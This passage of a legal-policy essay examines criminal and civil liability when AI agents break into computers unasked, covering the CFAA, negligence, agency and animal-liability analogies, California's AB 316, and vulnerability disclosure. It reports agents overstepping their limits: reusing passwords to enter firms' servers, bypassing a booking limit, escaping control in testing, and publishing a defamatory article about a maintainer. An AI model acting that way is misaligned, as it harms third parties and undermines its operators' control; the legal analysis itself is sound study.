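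Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* gives the usual summary of the charges against Aaron Swartz, 13 felony counts and a maximum of 35 years. These figures come from different indictments. The US attorney's office announced the 35-year maximum in July 2011, when Swartz faced four counts, and the 13 counts of September 2012 carried a higher maximum. Neither maximum is a good guide to the sentence he was likely to receive. Prosecutors had discussed a plea deal of four to six months, but he would have had to plead guilty to felonies. He died by suicide in January 2013, at 26, before his trial.

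Aaron Swartz does not fit easily among people who broke in by accident or for fun. He knew that JSTOR and MIT wanted him to stop, and he was taking the articles on purpose. The case became notorious for the gap between the few months in prison prosecutors offered him for pleading guilty and the several decades he could have faced if convicted at trial, which put great pressure on him to give up a trial.

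Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law in June 2013. It would have removed the phrase "exceeds authorized access" from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and limited the crime to people who knowingly got around a technical or physical barrier, so breaking a website's terms of use would not have been enough. The bill would also have stopped prosecutors from charging the same conduct twice to raise the penalty. It might not have protected Swartz, who connected his laptop to the network in a wiring closet, but the word "knowingly" would have helped a hobbyist whose agent got past a login page without his knowledge.

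The bill never got out of committee, and neither did a second version in 2015. The Justice Department wanted to keep the old wording to cover employees who misuse data they are allowed to see, and some businesses also opposed the change. Leaders in Congress were under more pressure to respond to large data breaches, and the main rival proposals, including one from the Obama administration, would have raised penalties. Eight years after the first bill, the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* achieved part of what Lofgren and Wyden wanted, but it did not change the penalties.

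### How courts count loss

Penalties under the CFAA depend heavily on "loss", which includes the victim's spending on investigation and repairs and the revenue lost while a service is down. Prosecutors can combine the losses of several victims over a year. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit allowed a jury to count the hours of salaried staff, even though their employer would have paid them anyway.

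Congress set the $5,000 threshold in 1996 and has not raised it for inflation. A company's spending on a security consultant can exceed it within a few days, even if the consultant finds nothing missing. The total loss therefore depends as much on how thoroughly the victim investigates as on what the intruder did.

Suppose a jury finds that the hobbyist who ignored the repair firm's email intended the later break-in and was reckless about the damage. The firm pays an investigator for 40 hours at $200 an hour ($8,000). Two employees spend 15 hours each on the problem at $50 an hour ($1,500). Restoring the corrupted files costs $600, and the firm loses $2,400 in orders while its site is down. The total is $12,500, so the offence is a felony with a maximum of five years in prison.

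The suggested sentence under the guidelines is much shorter. The table is based on their 2025 edition, and the second column is for a case in which the agent used the same password at ten similar firms.

| | One firm | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| Starting level for the offence | 6 | 6 |
| Increase for loss | +2 | +8 |
| Increase for ten or more victims | 0 | +2 |
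| Reduction for pleading guilty | −2 | −3 |
| Reduction for having no criminal record | −2 | −2 |
| Final level | 4 | 11 |
| Suggested sentence | 0–6 months | 8–14 months |

A hobbyist whose agent harmed one firm would very likely get probation. For ten firms, the sentencing guidelines point towards some time in custody, though judges have been free to depart from them since 2005. The hobbyist's state of mind is the same in both cases. A teenager with a modem would have needed weeks to go from one firm to ten, whereas an agent might do it overnight. In a CFAA case, the guidelines also count the firms' costs whether or not anyone could reasonably have foreseen them, which is hard on a person whose software is unpredictable.

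### Ways to avoid a prosecution

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers a person who enters a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, tries to avoid harming anyone, and uses the results mainly to make computers of that kind safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. The policy also rules out charges for trivial breaches of terms of use, such as embellishing a dating profile.

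The policy would help few operators of stray agents. Andrew had his agent report the gym's flaw, but the agent had found it while trying to get him into a class, so he was not solely testing security. The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. A defendant can't enforce it in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing.

In Britain, the National Crime Agency and regional police run Cyber Choices, a programme mainly for teenagers and young adults who have committed minor computer offences or seem likely to. A parent, teacher or police officer can refer someone. An officer then typically visits, explains the Computer Misuse Act and suggests legal alternatives, such as competitions, courses and jobs in security.

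Evidence that the visits reduce offending is thin, and there appears to be no controlled trial. The best results are for a related campaign, in which the agency bought search advertisements from late 2017 to mid-2018 warning young people in Britain that it was illegal to pay for attacks that knock websites offline. Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge found in 2019 that such attacks stopped growing in Britain during the campaign but kept growing in the United States. That is encouraging, although other differences between the two countries could explain the result.

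A visit of this kind might suit hobbyists. Many would be horrified to learn what their agents had done, and an officer could show them how to restrict the software. The visit would also settle what they knew if their agents did the same thing again. But someone would first have to identify the operator, and a programme built around teenagers who seek out hacking forums would be unlikely to find a man who wanted his agent to book a gym class.

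### Federal priorities for AI agents

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Section 4 requires the attorney general to prioritise charges against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). One example is "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a later criminal or unlawful purpose.

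The order creates no new crime and does not change the CFAA's requirement of intent. Its wording, under the heading "Protection Against Criminal Actors", fits the amateur who used agents to break into 14 companies, but it awkwardly describes someone whose agent went beyond what they intended. Trump signed the order more than a month before OpenAI's disclosure made such cases prominent.

At a hearing in September, FBI Director Kash Patel said in response to questions from Senator Hawley that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). He added that the government can't punish people who built something lawful that a criminal later altered. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate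 anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

Patel was talking about people who create models, which hobbyists rarely do. If he would apply the same test to operators, those who never wanted a break-in have little to fear from the FBI. But he presented the test partly as a matter of resources, and his answer at a hearing doesn't bind a US attorney or a state prosecutor. By early December 2026, no one had publicly reported a criminal charge against an individual whose agent had broken into a computer without being asked to.

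### Whether companies get more lenience than individuals

Winslow and Morris got probation, as did Austin after some time in custody. The headline of Above the Law's article on the Hugging Face break-in, "Humans Would Go To Prison For That", is therefore too strong as a prediction about amateurs. But all three defendants faced charges, whereas Tucker reports that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation into the AI companies by late September.

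The usual reply is that the companies did not intend the break-ins. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say they did. This is a good answer to the question of guilt, because everyone convicted in the cases above had chosen to enter a computer or run a program against one. Even Above the Law concedes that OpenAI has a very good case.

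Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The CFAA is a poor candidate because its recklessness offence still requires an intentional entry. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its system, replace its credentials and hire outside investigators, which would cost far more than $5,000. Nobody would have called that harmless if a student had caused it on purpose, so Techdirt's further argument that the lack of real damage helps the companies is less convincing.

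Intent also doesn't explain why investigators behaved differently. In 1990 they acted before establishing intent. They emptied the offices of a company that nobody suspected, and they indicted Neidorf for a scheme with Riggs that Riggs's testimony did not support. By contrast, the AI companies were able to investigate themselves and publish the results. Their accounts may well be accurate, but an investigation is the normal way to find out whether a suspect's story is true. Techdirt also quotes the news site TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors might have been keener if the models had been Chinese, which is speculative but not far-fetched.

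OpenAI faces two civil suits over its agents, neither of which can lead to prison. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company on September 29 under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California itself sued on November 16, according to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) in *Law at the Speed of AI*. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports an allegation that the company lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing.

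The complaint is weak about convictions and stronger about investigations, which matter more for hobbyists. The law on intent protects them as much as it protects OpenAI, but they are less able to show that it applies to them. The repair firm's logs would show somebody at the hobbyist's home address entering a password that wasn't his. That could well be enough for a search warrant, because police need good reason to expect evidence of a crime at his home, not proof of what he intended. They would probably take the computer, which also holds the agent's logs and his best evidence that he never asked for a break-in.

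An investigator would then have to interpret those logs. The investigator in Austin was misled by a joke about the Illuminati, and might have read a lot into a file with instructions for a "scientific programming God" not to back down. A hobbyist with an honest explanation would probably avoid conviction in the end, but might still face a large expense, since avoiding conviction cost Neidorf $100,000.

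## Who pays for the damage

If prosecutors dropped their case against the hobbyist who ignored the repair firm's email, the firm would still have $12,500 in costs. It could sue him for the money, and in most kinds of suit it would not have to prove that he meant to break in. American courts award damages for carelessness and, for a few activities, even without fault. The firm would also have to show only that its account was more likely true than not. Civil law therefore seems better suited than criminal law to harm that nobody intended, although a victim can collect little from someone who has no money.

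### Suing under the CFAA

Congress added a civil action to the CFAA in 1994. Subsection (g) of *Title 18 § 1030* lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation of this section" sue the violator for compensation or a court order to stop. The plaintiff must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The case must also involve one of five factors: a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, or damage to certain government computers. *Key Issues in Computer Fraud and Abuse* (2018), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, lists most of these factors.

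These factors exclude most small victims. The person who lost a place in Andrew's gym class lost far less than $5,000. If an agent cost each of ten firms $900 in separate break-ins, a prosecutor could add the losses together as one course of conduct, but the statute allows this only in cases brought by the government.

The word "violation" is a bigger obstacle, because the firm must show that the hobbyist did what the criminal provisions forbid. The provisions most likely to apply require intentional access. A civil claim over access before he read the firm's email would fail for the same reason as a prosecution. For access after he read it, the firm would have a better chance than a prosecutor, because its burden of proof is lighter. The firm could not sue the developer under the CFAA for careless work, because subsection (g) rules out claims for "negligent design or manufacture" of software.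 It would have to rely on state law.

### Negligence

A negligence claim requires the firm to prove that the hobbyist failed to take reasonable care, that harm of this kind was foreseeable and that his carelessness caused its loss. His intentions don't matter. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) recommend objective standards like this one for AI generally. They warn that if liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using software that has no intentions.

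Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Under his test, a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one in 100,000 runs of an agent ends in a break-in that causes $12,500 in damage. The expected damage is 12.5 cents a run, or $6 a day on OpenClaw's half-hourly schedule. Having the agent ask before it logs in anywhere new would occasionally take the hobbyist a few seconds. Nobody knows the real probability, but even if it were much lower, a hobbyist who skipped such an easy precaution would still look careless.

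Foreseeability is harder. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) notes that neither the user nor the developer can predict the particular steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that courts need only ask whether failures of this general kind were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test helps establish a duty of care but says it does not help divide the blame.

The incidents of 2026 strengthen the general answer. A hobbyist who started an agent in January could plausibly say that nobody expected it to break into anything. By December, several AI companies had disclosed break-ins and a government agency had advised people to approve their agents' actions. After that, a hobbyist can't excuse himself by saying he doesn't follow AI news, because the standard is what a reasonable person running such software would know. He can still point out that the companies' agents were taking a test and his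 was not. He might well win if he had used ordinary settings, but probably not if he had supplied hacking tools and turned off every approval prompt.

The firm may also have trouble recovering its costs. Many American courts refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak emptied a neighbourhood. Corrupted files might count as damaged property, though courts have disagreed about whether data qualifies. The cost of checking a system after a harmless entry would be harder to recover, even though that cost was the British Law Commission's main reason for making entry a crime.

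If the firm sued a developer, it would have to show that a careful company would have tested or restricted the agent more. It could more easily prove that the harm was foreseeable, particularly if the developer's own agents had escaped. But the developer could blame the hobbyist's settings, and courts might hesitate to rule that a developer owes a duty to every stranger whose computer an agent could reach.

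### Why an AI agent is not legally an agent

An employer generally pays for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. If the same rule covered AI agents, the firm wouldn't have to argue about reasonable care. But Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that legal agency requires both parties to consent. The principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so. Software can't agree to anything, so it can't be an agent in this legal sense.

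The rules about authority also assume a human agent. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who must get a document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and chooses a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. The assistant probably has authority, because the test is what the agent reasonably believes the principal wanted. Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, partly by limiting what agents can do through APIs. That is sensible, but it depends on other people's software, and the gym's booking system had an API but apparently lacked the necessary check.

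Other scholars want courts to attribute an agent's conduct to people without treating the software as a person. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, says that the attribution of agents' actions to their owners is "not in serious dispute". But even if a court treated the agent's login as the hobbyist's act, it could still require proof that he was careless.

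Making the agent a legal person would do little to help the firm. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find and replace. An agent may have no such person behind it. It may also have no money, a problem the historian Yuval Noah Harari raised, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026).

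Yao applies the law on workers to agents by analogy. People who hire independent contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' wrongs, and a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent resembles them. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. For liability, Yao would look first to whoever built an agent that could make such a commitment without asking. If an agent abandons its user's goal altogether, Yao would free the user from liability entirely, comparing the agent to an employee on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes.

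This is generous to users. Someone harmed by a human contractor can sue the contractor, but someone harmed by an AI agent would be able to sue only the developer. An employer escapes liability for an employee's frolic because the employee was pursuing his own interests, and an agent probably has none. Under Yao's control test, a hobbyist who sets a goal and leaves the agent to run unattended is also less exposed to liability than one who supervises each step.

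### California's AB 316

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Act has no exemption for individuals or unpaid projects, so it applies to hobbyists and volunteer developers as well as companies.

AB 316 does not make any defendant automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Business groups had worried that an earlier version would exclude such evidence, but amendments of September 2 clarified that it is allowed, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), a Senate floor analysis. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) adds that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

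The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence. Its example was Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and the tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02. AB 316 therefore probably changes few results. It may matter most for arguments like Yao's about frolic, since "the agent went off on its own" is close to the defence the Act forbids. The hobbyist would have to argue instead that he couldn't have foreseen the break-in.

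AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, although the Act gives no date and secondary sources disagree. California's general rule delays a statute until the January after a 90-day period, which would have meant 2027 for a bill signed on October 13, 2025. But under a separate rule in the California Constitution, a bill takes effect on the next January 1 if legislators pass it before the recess in the middle of their two-year session and it is still with the governor when the recess begins. Micheli (2025) gives the same date for bills signed that October.

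### Product liability

Under American product liability law, a person can recover for injury or property damage caused by a defective product without proving that the seller was careless in the ordinary sense. For a design defect, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The alternative design could have the agent ask the user before doing anything irreversible or anything that affects other people. Yao proposes a standard for developers that includes this step and reliable logs.

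A product liability claim would fail against an ordinary hobbyist, who hasn't sold anyone a product. To win against a developer, the firm must persuade a court that software is a product and that corrupted files are property. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. A claim over OpenClaw would be harder to win because OpenClaw is free, and strict product liability normally applies to commercial sellers.

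The European Union answered some of these questions in a 2024 directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Only individuals can claim under it, so the repair firm could not.

### Liability for dangerous animals

Commenters on MJ Rathbun's attack quickly drew comparisons to dogs. Jonas' Corner, a personal blog, remarks that an owner whose dog bites a stranger in a park can't call it a "canine social experiment". The blog exaggerates in saying that people can currently deploy agents with "zero liability", since negligence and defamation law already apply.

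The traditional rules for animals vary more than the comparison suggests. Someone who keeps a tiger pays for the harm it does, however careful he was. A dog's owner pays without proof of carelessness only if he knew or had reason to know that this dog was dangerous, though many states, including California, have statutes making owners pay for a first bite. Under the oldest rule, which may be the most relevant, owners of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land pay for the damage, whether or not they were careless.

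If courts treated agents as cattle, the firm would only have to prove that the hobbyist's agent got in and caused damage. If they treated agents as dogs, the firm would also have to prove that the hobbyist knew of earlier misbehaviour. Andrew's agent had already got past the gym's booking limit, which would count against him. The developer would owe nothing under either rule, because both apply to an animal's keeper, not its breeder.

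But a dog stays the same animal, while an operator can change an agent's model in a minute. MJ Rathbun's operator switched among several models. Good behaviour under one model is weak evidence of good behaviour under the next, and an operator might claim that the one-bite rule excuses the first harm done under each new model.

### Who would be liable for MJ Rathbun's article

The article harmed Scott Shambaugh's reputation, so his natural claim would be defamation. In the United States he would have to prove that the article contained a false statement of fact about him and that the defendant was at least negligent. An accusation of "gatekeeping" is probably only an opinion, so he would need to point to specific false statements of fact. According to The Shamblog, the agent's posts contained "obvious factual hallucinations".

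The operator admitted not reviewing the article. According to the operator, the agent had instructions to blog frequently, and when it reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". This is good evidence of negligence, but negligence wouldn't be enough if a court classed Shambaugh as a public figure. He would then have to prove that the operator knew the claims were false or seriously doubted them, and someone who hadn't read the article could have done neither. A volunteer who turned down a routine submission is probably a private person, though, and courts are reluctant to let defendants rely on fame that their own attack created.

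The operator's later conduct may be easier to judge. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", and the article stayed up. Some American courts hold people liable for leaving a defamatory statement on property they control after they learn of it. A claim on that basis would not depend on what the operator could have foreseen.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction and a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack. This uncertainty could be decisive in a criminal case but matters less in a defamation case, because the operator was arguably negligent even if the agent acted alone, and plainly at fault if they directed or approved the attack. According to *When AI Speaks for Itself*, an article by the law firm Bennett Jones, defamation plaintiffs in Canada need not prove even carelessness,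 and a user might be liable for giving an agent a certain role or leaving out safeguards.

A claim against the model's developer would be harder. In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a false allegation by ChatGPT (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). One reason was that a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist using ChatGPT would not have taken the output as fact. That reasoning applies poorly to a public blog post, whose readers had not asked a chatbot anything. But the court also found that the plaintiff, Mark Walters, had failed to prove negligence. Shambaugh would have to prove it too, and would first have to find out which company's model wrote the post.

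Yao divides the fault in this case between the operator and the developer. The operator's share depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warnings. The developer may still bear the main liability if the software let an agent publish damaging claims about people without a review step. Yao adds that permission to "send replies autonomously" should not excuse a design that lets an agent invent defamatory facts.

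The division is reasonable for a company's commercial product but less convincing for OpenClaw, a free tool that its users can rewrite. This operator chose to have no review and wanted to see what would happen, so a jury might reasonably put most of the fault on the operator. Shambaugh had also rejected the code under a rule designed for this problem. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a post from a Berlin research institute, explains that matplotlib required every contribution to have a human contact who could take responsibility for it.

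### Defendants who can't pay

A victim who wins in court may still not get paid. MJ Rathbun's operator is still anonymous, and many hobbyists could not pay a large judgment. The victim might be able to collect from the developer instead, but the amount depends on the state. Suppose a jury finds the hobbyist 90% at fault for the repair firm's $12,500 loss and the developer 10%. In California, the firm could collect all of it from the developer, because defendants are jointly liable for economic losses. In Texas, the developer would owe only $1,250. The California rule protects victims, but it could ruin a volunteer project that is slightly at fault in many cases.

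Insurance would spread the cost. A typical American home policy covers accidental injury and damage to tangible property, so it might pay for a dog bite but not for corrupted files. Yao notes that the insurer HSB announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026, which shows that at least one insurer is willing to take on the risk but doesn't help hobbyists. Li explains that insurers find the risk difficult to price because agents behave unpredictably and leave little record of what they did. Yao suggests lower premiums for systems with good logs and confirmation steps, and concedes that victims may need compulsory insurance or a compensation fund when the person responsible can't pay.

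Missing records are a related problem. Yao would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled them, usually the developer. On a home computer that is the hobbyist, who could lose the case for wiping the machine after learning of a complaint. This rule would not help a victim who can't find the hobbyist.

Strict liability could also discourage harmless experiments. A student who tests an agent on her own files endangers nobody, but she might give up if any escape could cost her $125,000. Dickinson argues more generally, against lawmakers who want to prepare the law for every new technology, that the future needs protection from the law. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would extend users' strict liability to criminal law for risks that are common knowledge, which seems excessive for people who took sensible precautions.

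Supporters can reply that strict liability hasn't stopped people from keeping dogs, but an agent might enter ten firms overnight, while a dog bites one person at a time. A better answer is to limit strict liability to agents that can act on other people's systems without their user's approval. The student could then avoid it by keeping her agent offline, and a hobbyist could do so by approving each login.

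### Better precedents than hackers

In the gym case, who pays depends on what the agent is compared to. If Andrew's agent is like an employee, he pays for the stranger's lost place, since booking classes was its job. If it is like a contractor, he probably doesn't. If it is like a dog, he pays because he had seen it misbehave. Product law would make the developer pay for damage to property, but a place in a class is hardly property. If Andrew is treated as a hacker, he is probably not guilty of anything.

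Animal law is the best of these precedents for operators. People have long been held responsible for harm done by animals they keep for their own benefit and can't fully control, and the dog rule takes account of what an owner has learned about the dog. Product liability is a better precedent for commercial developers, who choose the default settings. The employee comparison is weaker because it depends largely on whether the agent is more like an employee or a contractor, and software fits neither description.

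Hacking law remains the right precedent for an operator who wanted the agent to break in. It also covers the cost of checking a system that an intruder left unchanged, a loss the other precedents tend to omit.

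## Disclosure: reporting flaws, and reporting harm done by one's own agent

After the gym break-in, Andrew had his agent report the flaw to the company that supplied the booking software. He was following a custom, now called coordinated disclosure, that security researchers and software makers had spent about twenty years arguing over. A person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed time. The custom suits people who find flaws, but it has no rule for a case like Andrew's, in which the agent had also used the flaw on somebody.

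### How finders and makers reached a bargain

In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw in widely used software could do little about it. The maker might ignore him or threaten to sue. He could write to CERT, the response centre that the US government funded after the Morris worm, but CERT generally published nothing until the maker had a fix, which could take a very long time. Until then, customers kept using the software without knowing it was unsafe, and any intruder who had found the same flaw could exploit it.

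Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 for people who were tired of waiting for flaws to be fixed. Members immediately published details of the flaws they found, sometimes with working code to exploit them, a practice known as full disclosure. Administrators could then protect their own machines, and public embarrassment gave software makers a reason to fix flaws quickly. But the posts were just as useful to intruders, especially amateurs who couldn't have found the flaws themselves.

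In 2000, a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that offered makers a way to avoid such surprises. A maker that answered promptly and kept the finder informed could expect him to delay publishing the flaw while it worked on a fix. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal wrote a fuller version in February 2002 for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They soon withdrew it because members objected that the group should not regulate how people behave, but much of it survived in later policies. These policies differed mainly in how much time the maker had to fix a flaw.

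| Policy | Year | Time for the maker | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain Forest Puppy | 2000 | 5 working days to reply | The finder may publish if he hears nothing |
| CERT | 2000 | 45 days | CERT normally publishes, with or without a fix |
| Christey and Wysopal | 2002 | 7 days to reply, 30 to fix the flaw | The finder keeps the details back for another 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws | 2014 | 90 days | Google publishes the details |

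Each side now has fairly definite duties. The finder tells the maker first, explains the flaw well enough for someone else to reproduce it, does no more than is needed to prove it, and keeps quiet until the deadline. The maker provides an address for reports, answers them, fixes the flaw, warns its customers and credits the finder. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, describes the maker's duties in detail but sets no single deadline for a fix. The older name for this practice, "responsible disclosure", has gone out of favour, partly because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

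Deadlines probably do speed up fixes. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) compared flaws before and after they became public. Public disclosure made a software maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google reported in 2022 that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Google had no comparison group, so part of that improvement may have happened without deadlines.

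Faster fixes can also expose customers to attack, however. In an earlier study using decoy computers, Arora and two colleagues found that attacks jumped when a maker patched a previously unknown flaw. Intruders could use the patch to find the flaw, and many customers had not yet installed it.

Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, added money to the bargain. Netscape offered them for its web browser in 1995, and they became common after 2010, when Google and others began paying and companies such as HackerOne were founded to run the programmes. A bounty lets an amateur lawfully earn money from the skill that got Herbert Zinn sent to prison. It also usually comes with written permission to test the system, which may matter more to the amateur than the money.

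### Safe harbors

None of this stopped makers from going to court. In August 2008, Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students under the CFAA shortly before they were due to speak at the hacker conference DEF CON about weaknesses in the city's subway fare cards. A judge ordered them not to give the talk, and another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. The order did little to keep the flaws secret, because the organisers had already handed out the students' slides.

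A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people from legal action if they meet stated conditions. Many companies now publish one. IBM (2025) protects people who access a computer "solely for purposes of good-faith testing" and take care to avoid harm. These terms closely follow the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy. HackerOne offers standard wording that other companies can adopt. It excludes research done for extortion and advises people to ask first if they aren't sure whether something is allowed.

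Such promises bind only the company that makes them, not a prosecutor or another firm whose data is on the same server. The company also sets the conditions, and a researcher who accidentally breaks one may lose the protection when he most needs it.

In 2023 Belgium created a legal safe harbour for people who enter a system to look for flaws. They commit no offence if they have no intent to defraud or harm, do only what is necessary to prove the flaw, and publish nothing without the consent of the national cybersecurity centre. Since a revision in 2024, they must also notify the centre and the system's owner within 24 hours of finding the flaw. Portugal passed a similar law in December 2025. It bars phishing and malicious software, forbids seeking any profit beyond ordinary professional pay, and requires finders to delete, within ten days of the fix, any data they obtained. Britain's Computer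 Misuse Act was passed in 1990 without such a defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one, which campaigners had wanted for years.

A hobbyist whose agent strayed would probably fall outside all of these. The synthesiser agent took a file from the repair firm's server, which is more than is needed to show that a password works. Its owner would meet one of Belgium's conditions, because he had no intent to harm. But he wasn't looking for flaws, and he would easily miss a 24-hour deadline if he rarely read his logs.

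### Flaws in AI models

People who tested AI models had even less protection than those who tested websites. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed flaws. A ban is milder than a lawsuit, but it can end a project because a researcher can't test a commercial model without an account.

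HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that join promise to take no legal action and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized work. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Her concern is reasonable, since the policy covers security flaws, and a model that gives dangerous advice may have no security flaw.

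The framework is voluntary, and the largest developers have kept closer control. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI chooses who joins its network of outside testers and which of them to use. In its terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing and to do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists.

AI flaws are also harder to fit into the old bargain because many of them have no clean fix. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an evaluation group, counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly defined, could lead to concrete harm soon and has a feasible technical fix. It classes most problems with a model's conduct as "behavioral flaws" and handles them separately. An agent's readiness to try a default password would usually be a behavioral flaw. The developer can retrain the model and add safeguards, but has no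 faulty line of code to remove, so a deadline makes less sense than it does for a flaw the developer can finish fixing.

OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme in March for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws. The programme accepts reports of OpenAI's agents taking harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material. It does not accept ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Someone who reports that hidden text can hijack an agent must show that the attack works at least half the time. This is a sensible way to keep out flukes, but if OpenAI applied the same test to agents that break in without being tricked, it would exclude nearly every case, since such break-ins were very rare even in Anthropic's tests.

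State legislators have not done much for researchers either. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate developers, and none has a safe harbor for security research done with AI. One from Michigan would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model). The drafters were presumably thinking of attacks on power grids, but a developer that read the phrase broadly might restrict researchers who use its model on systems they have permission to test.

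### What happened to curl

Coordinated disclosure also relies on flaws being hard to find, so that a maker receives reports slowly enough to read them. AI has removed that limit for curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. A small team maintains it, though its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are perhaps thirty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices.

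curl began paying bounties through HackerOne in 2019. Stenberg's posts on daniel.haxx.se report that the programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in reports that chatbots had made up. The news site LWN lists what Stenberg tried. He made people declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and he shamed them in public, which helped a little. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

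Good reports then replaced the bad ones and proved harder to deal with. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that junk was no longer a problem. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, nearly every reporter was using AI, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By May, more than one arrived each day. A maintainer can reject nonsense, but for a good report he has to check the claim, write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and draft an advisory. Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as he had announced in *curl summer of bliss*.

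Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from October 26 people should post curl flaws of low or medium severity on the project's public issue tracker. Only serious flaws would still be kept private. Stenberg admitted that this gives intruders slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw, but he hoped that more people would help with the work. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urged other projects to consider something similar.

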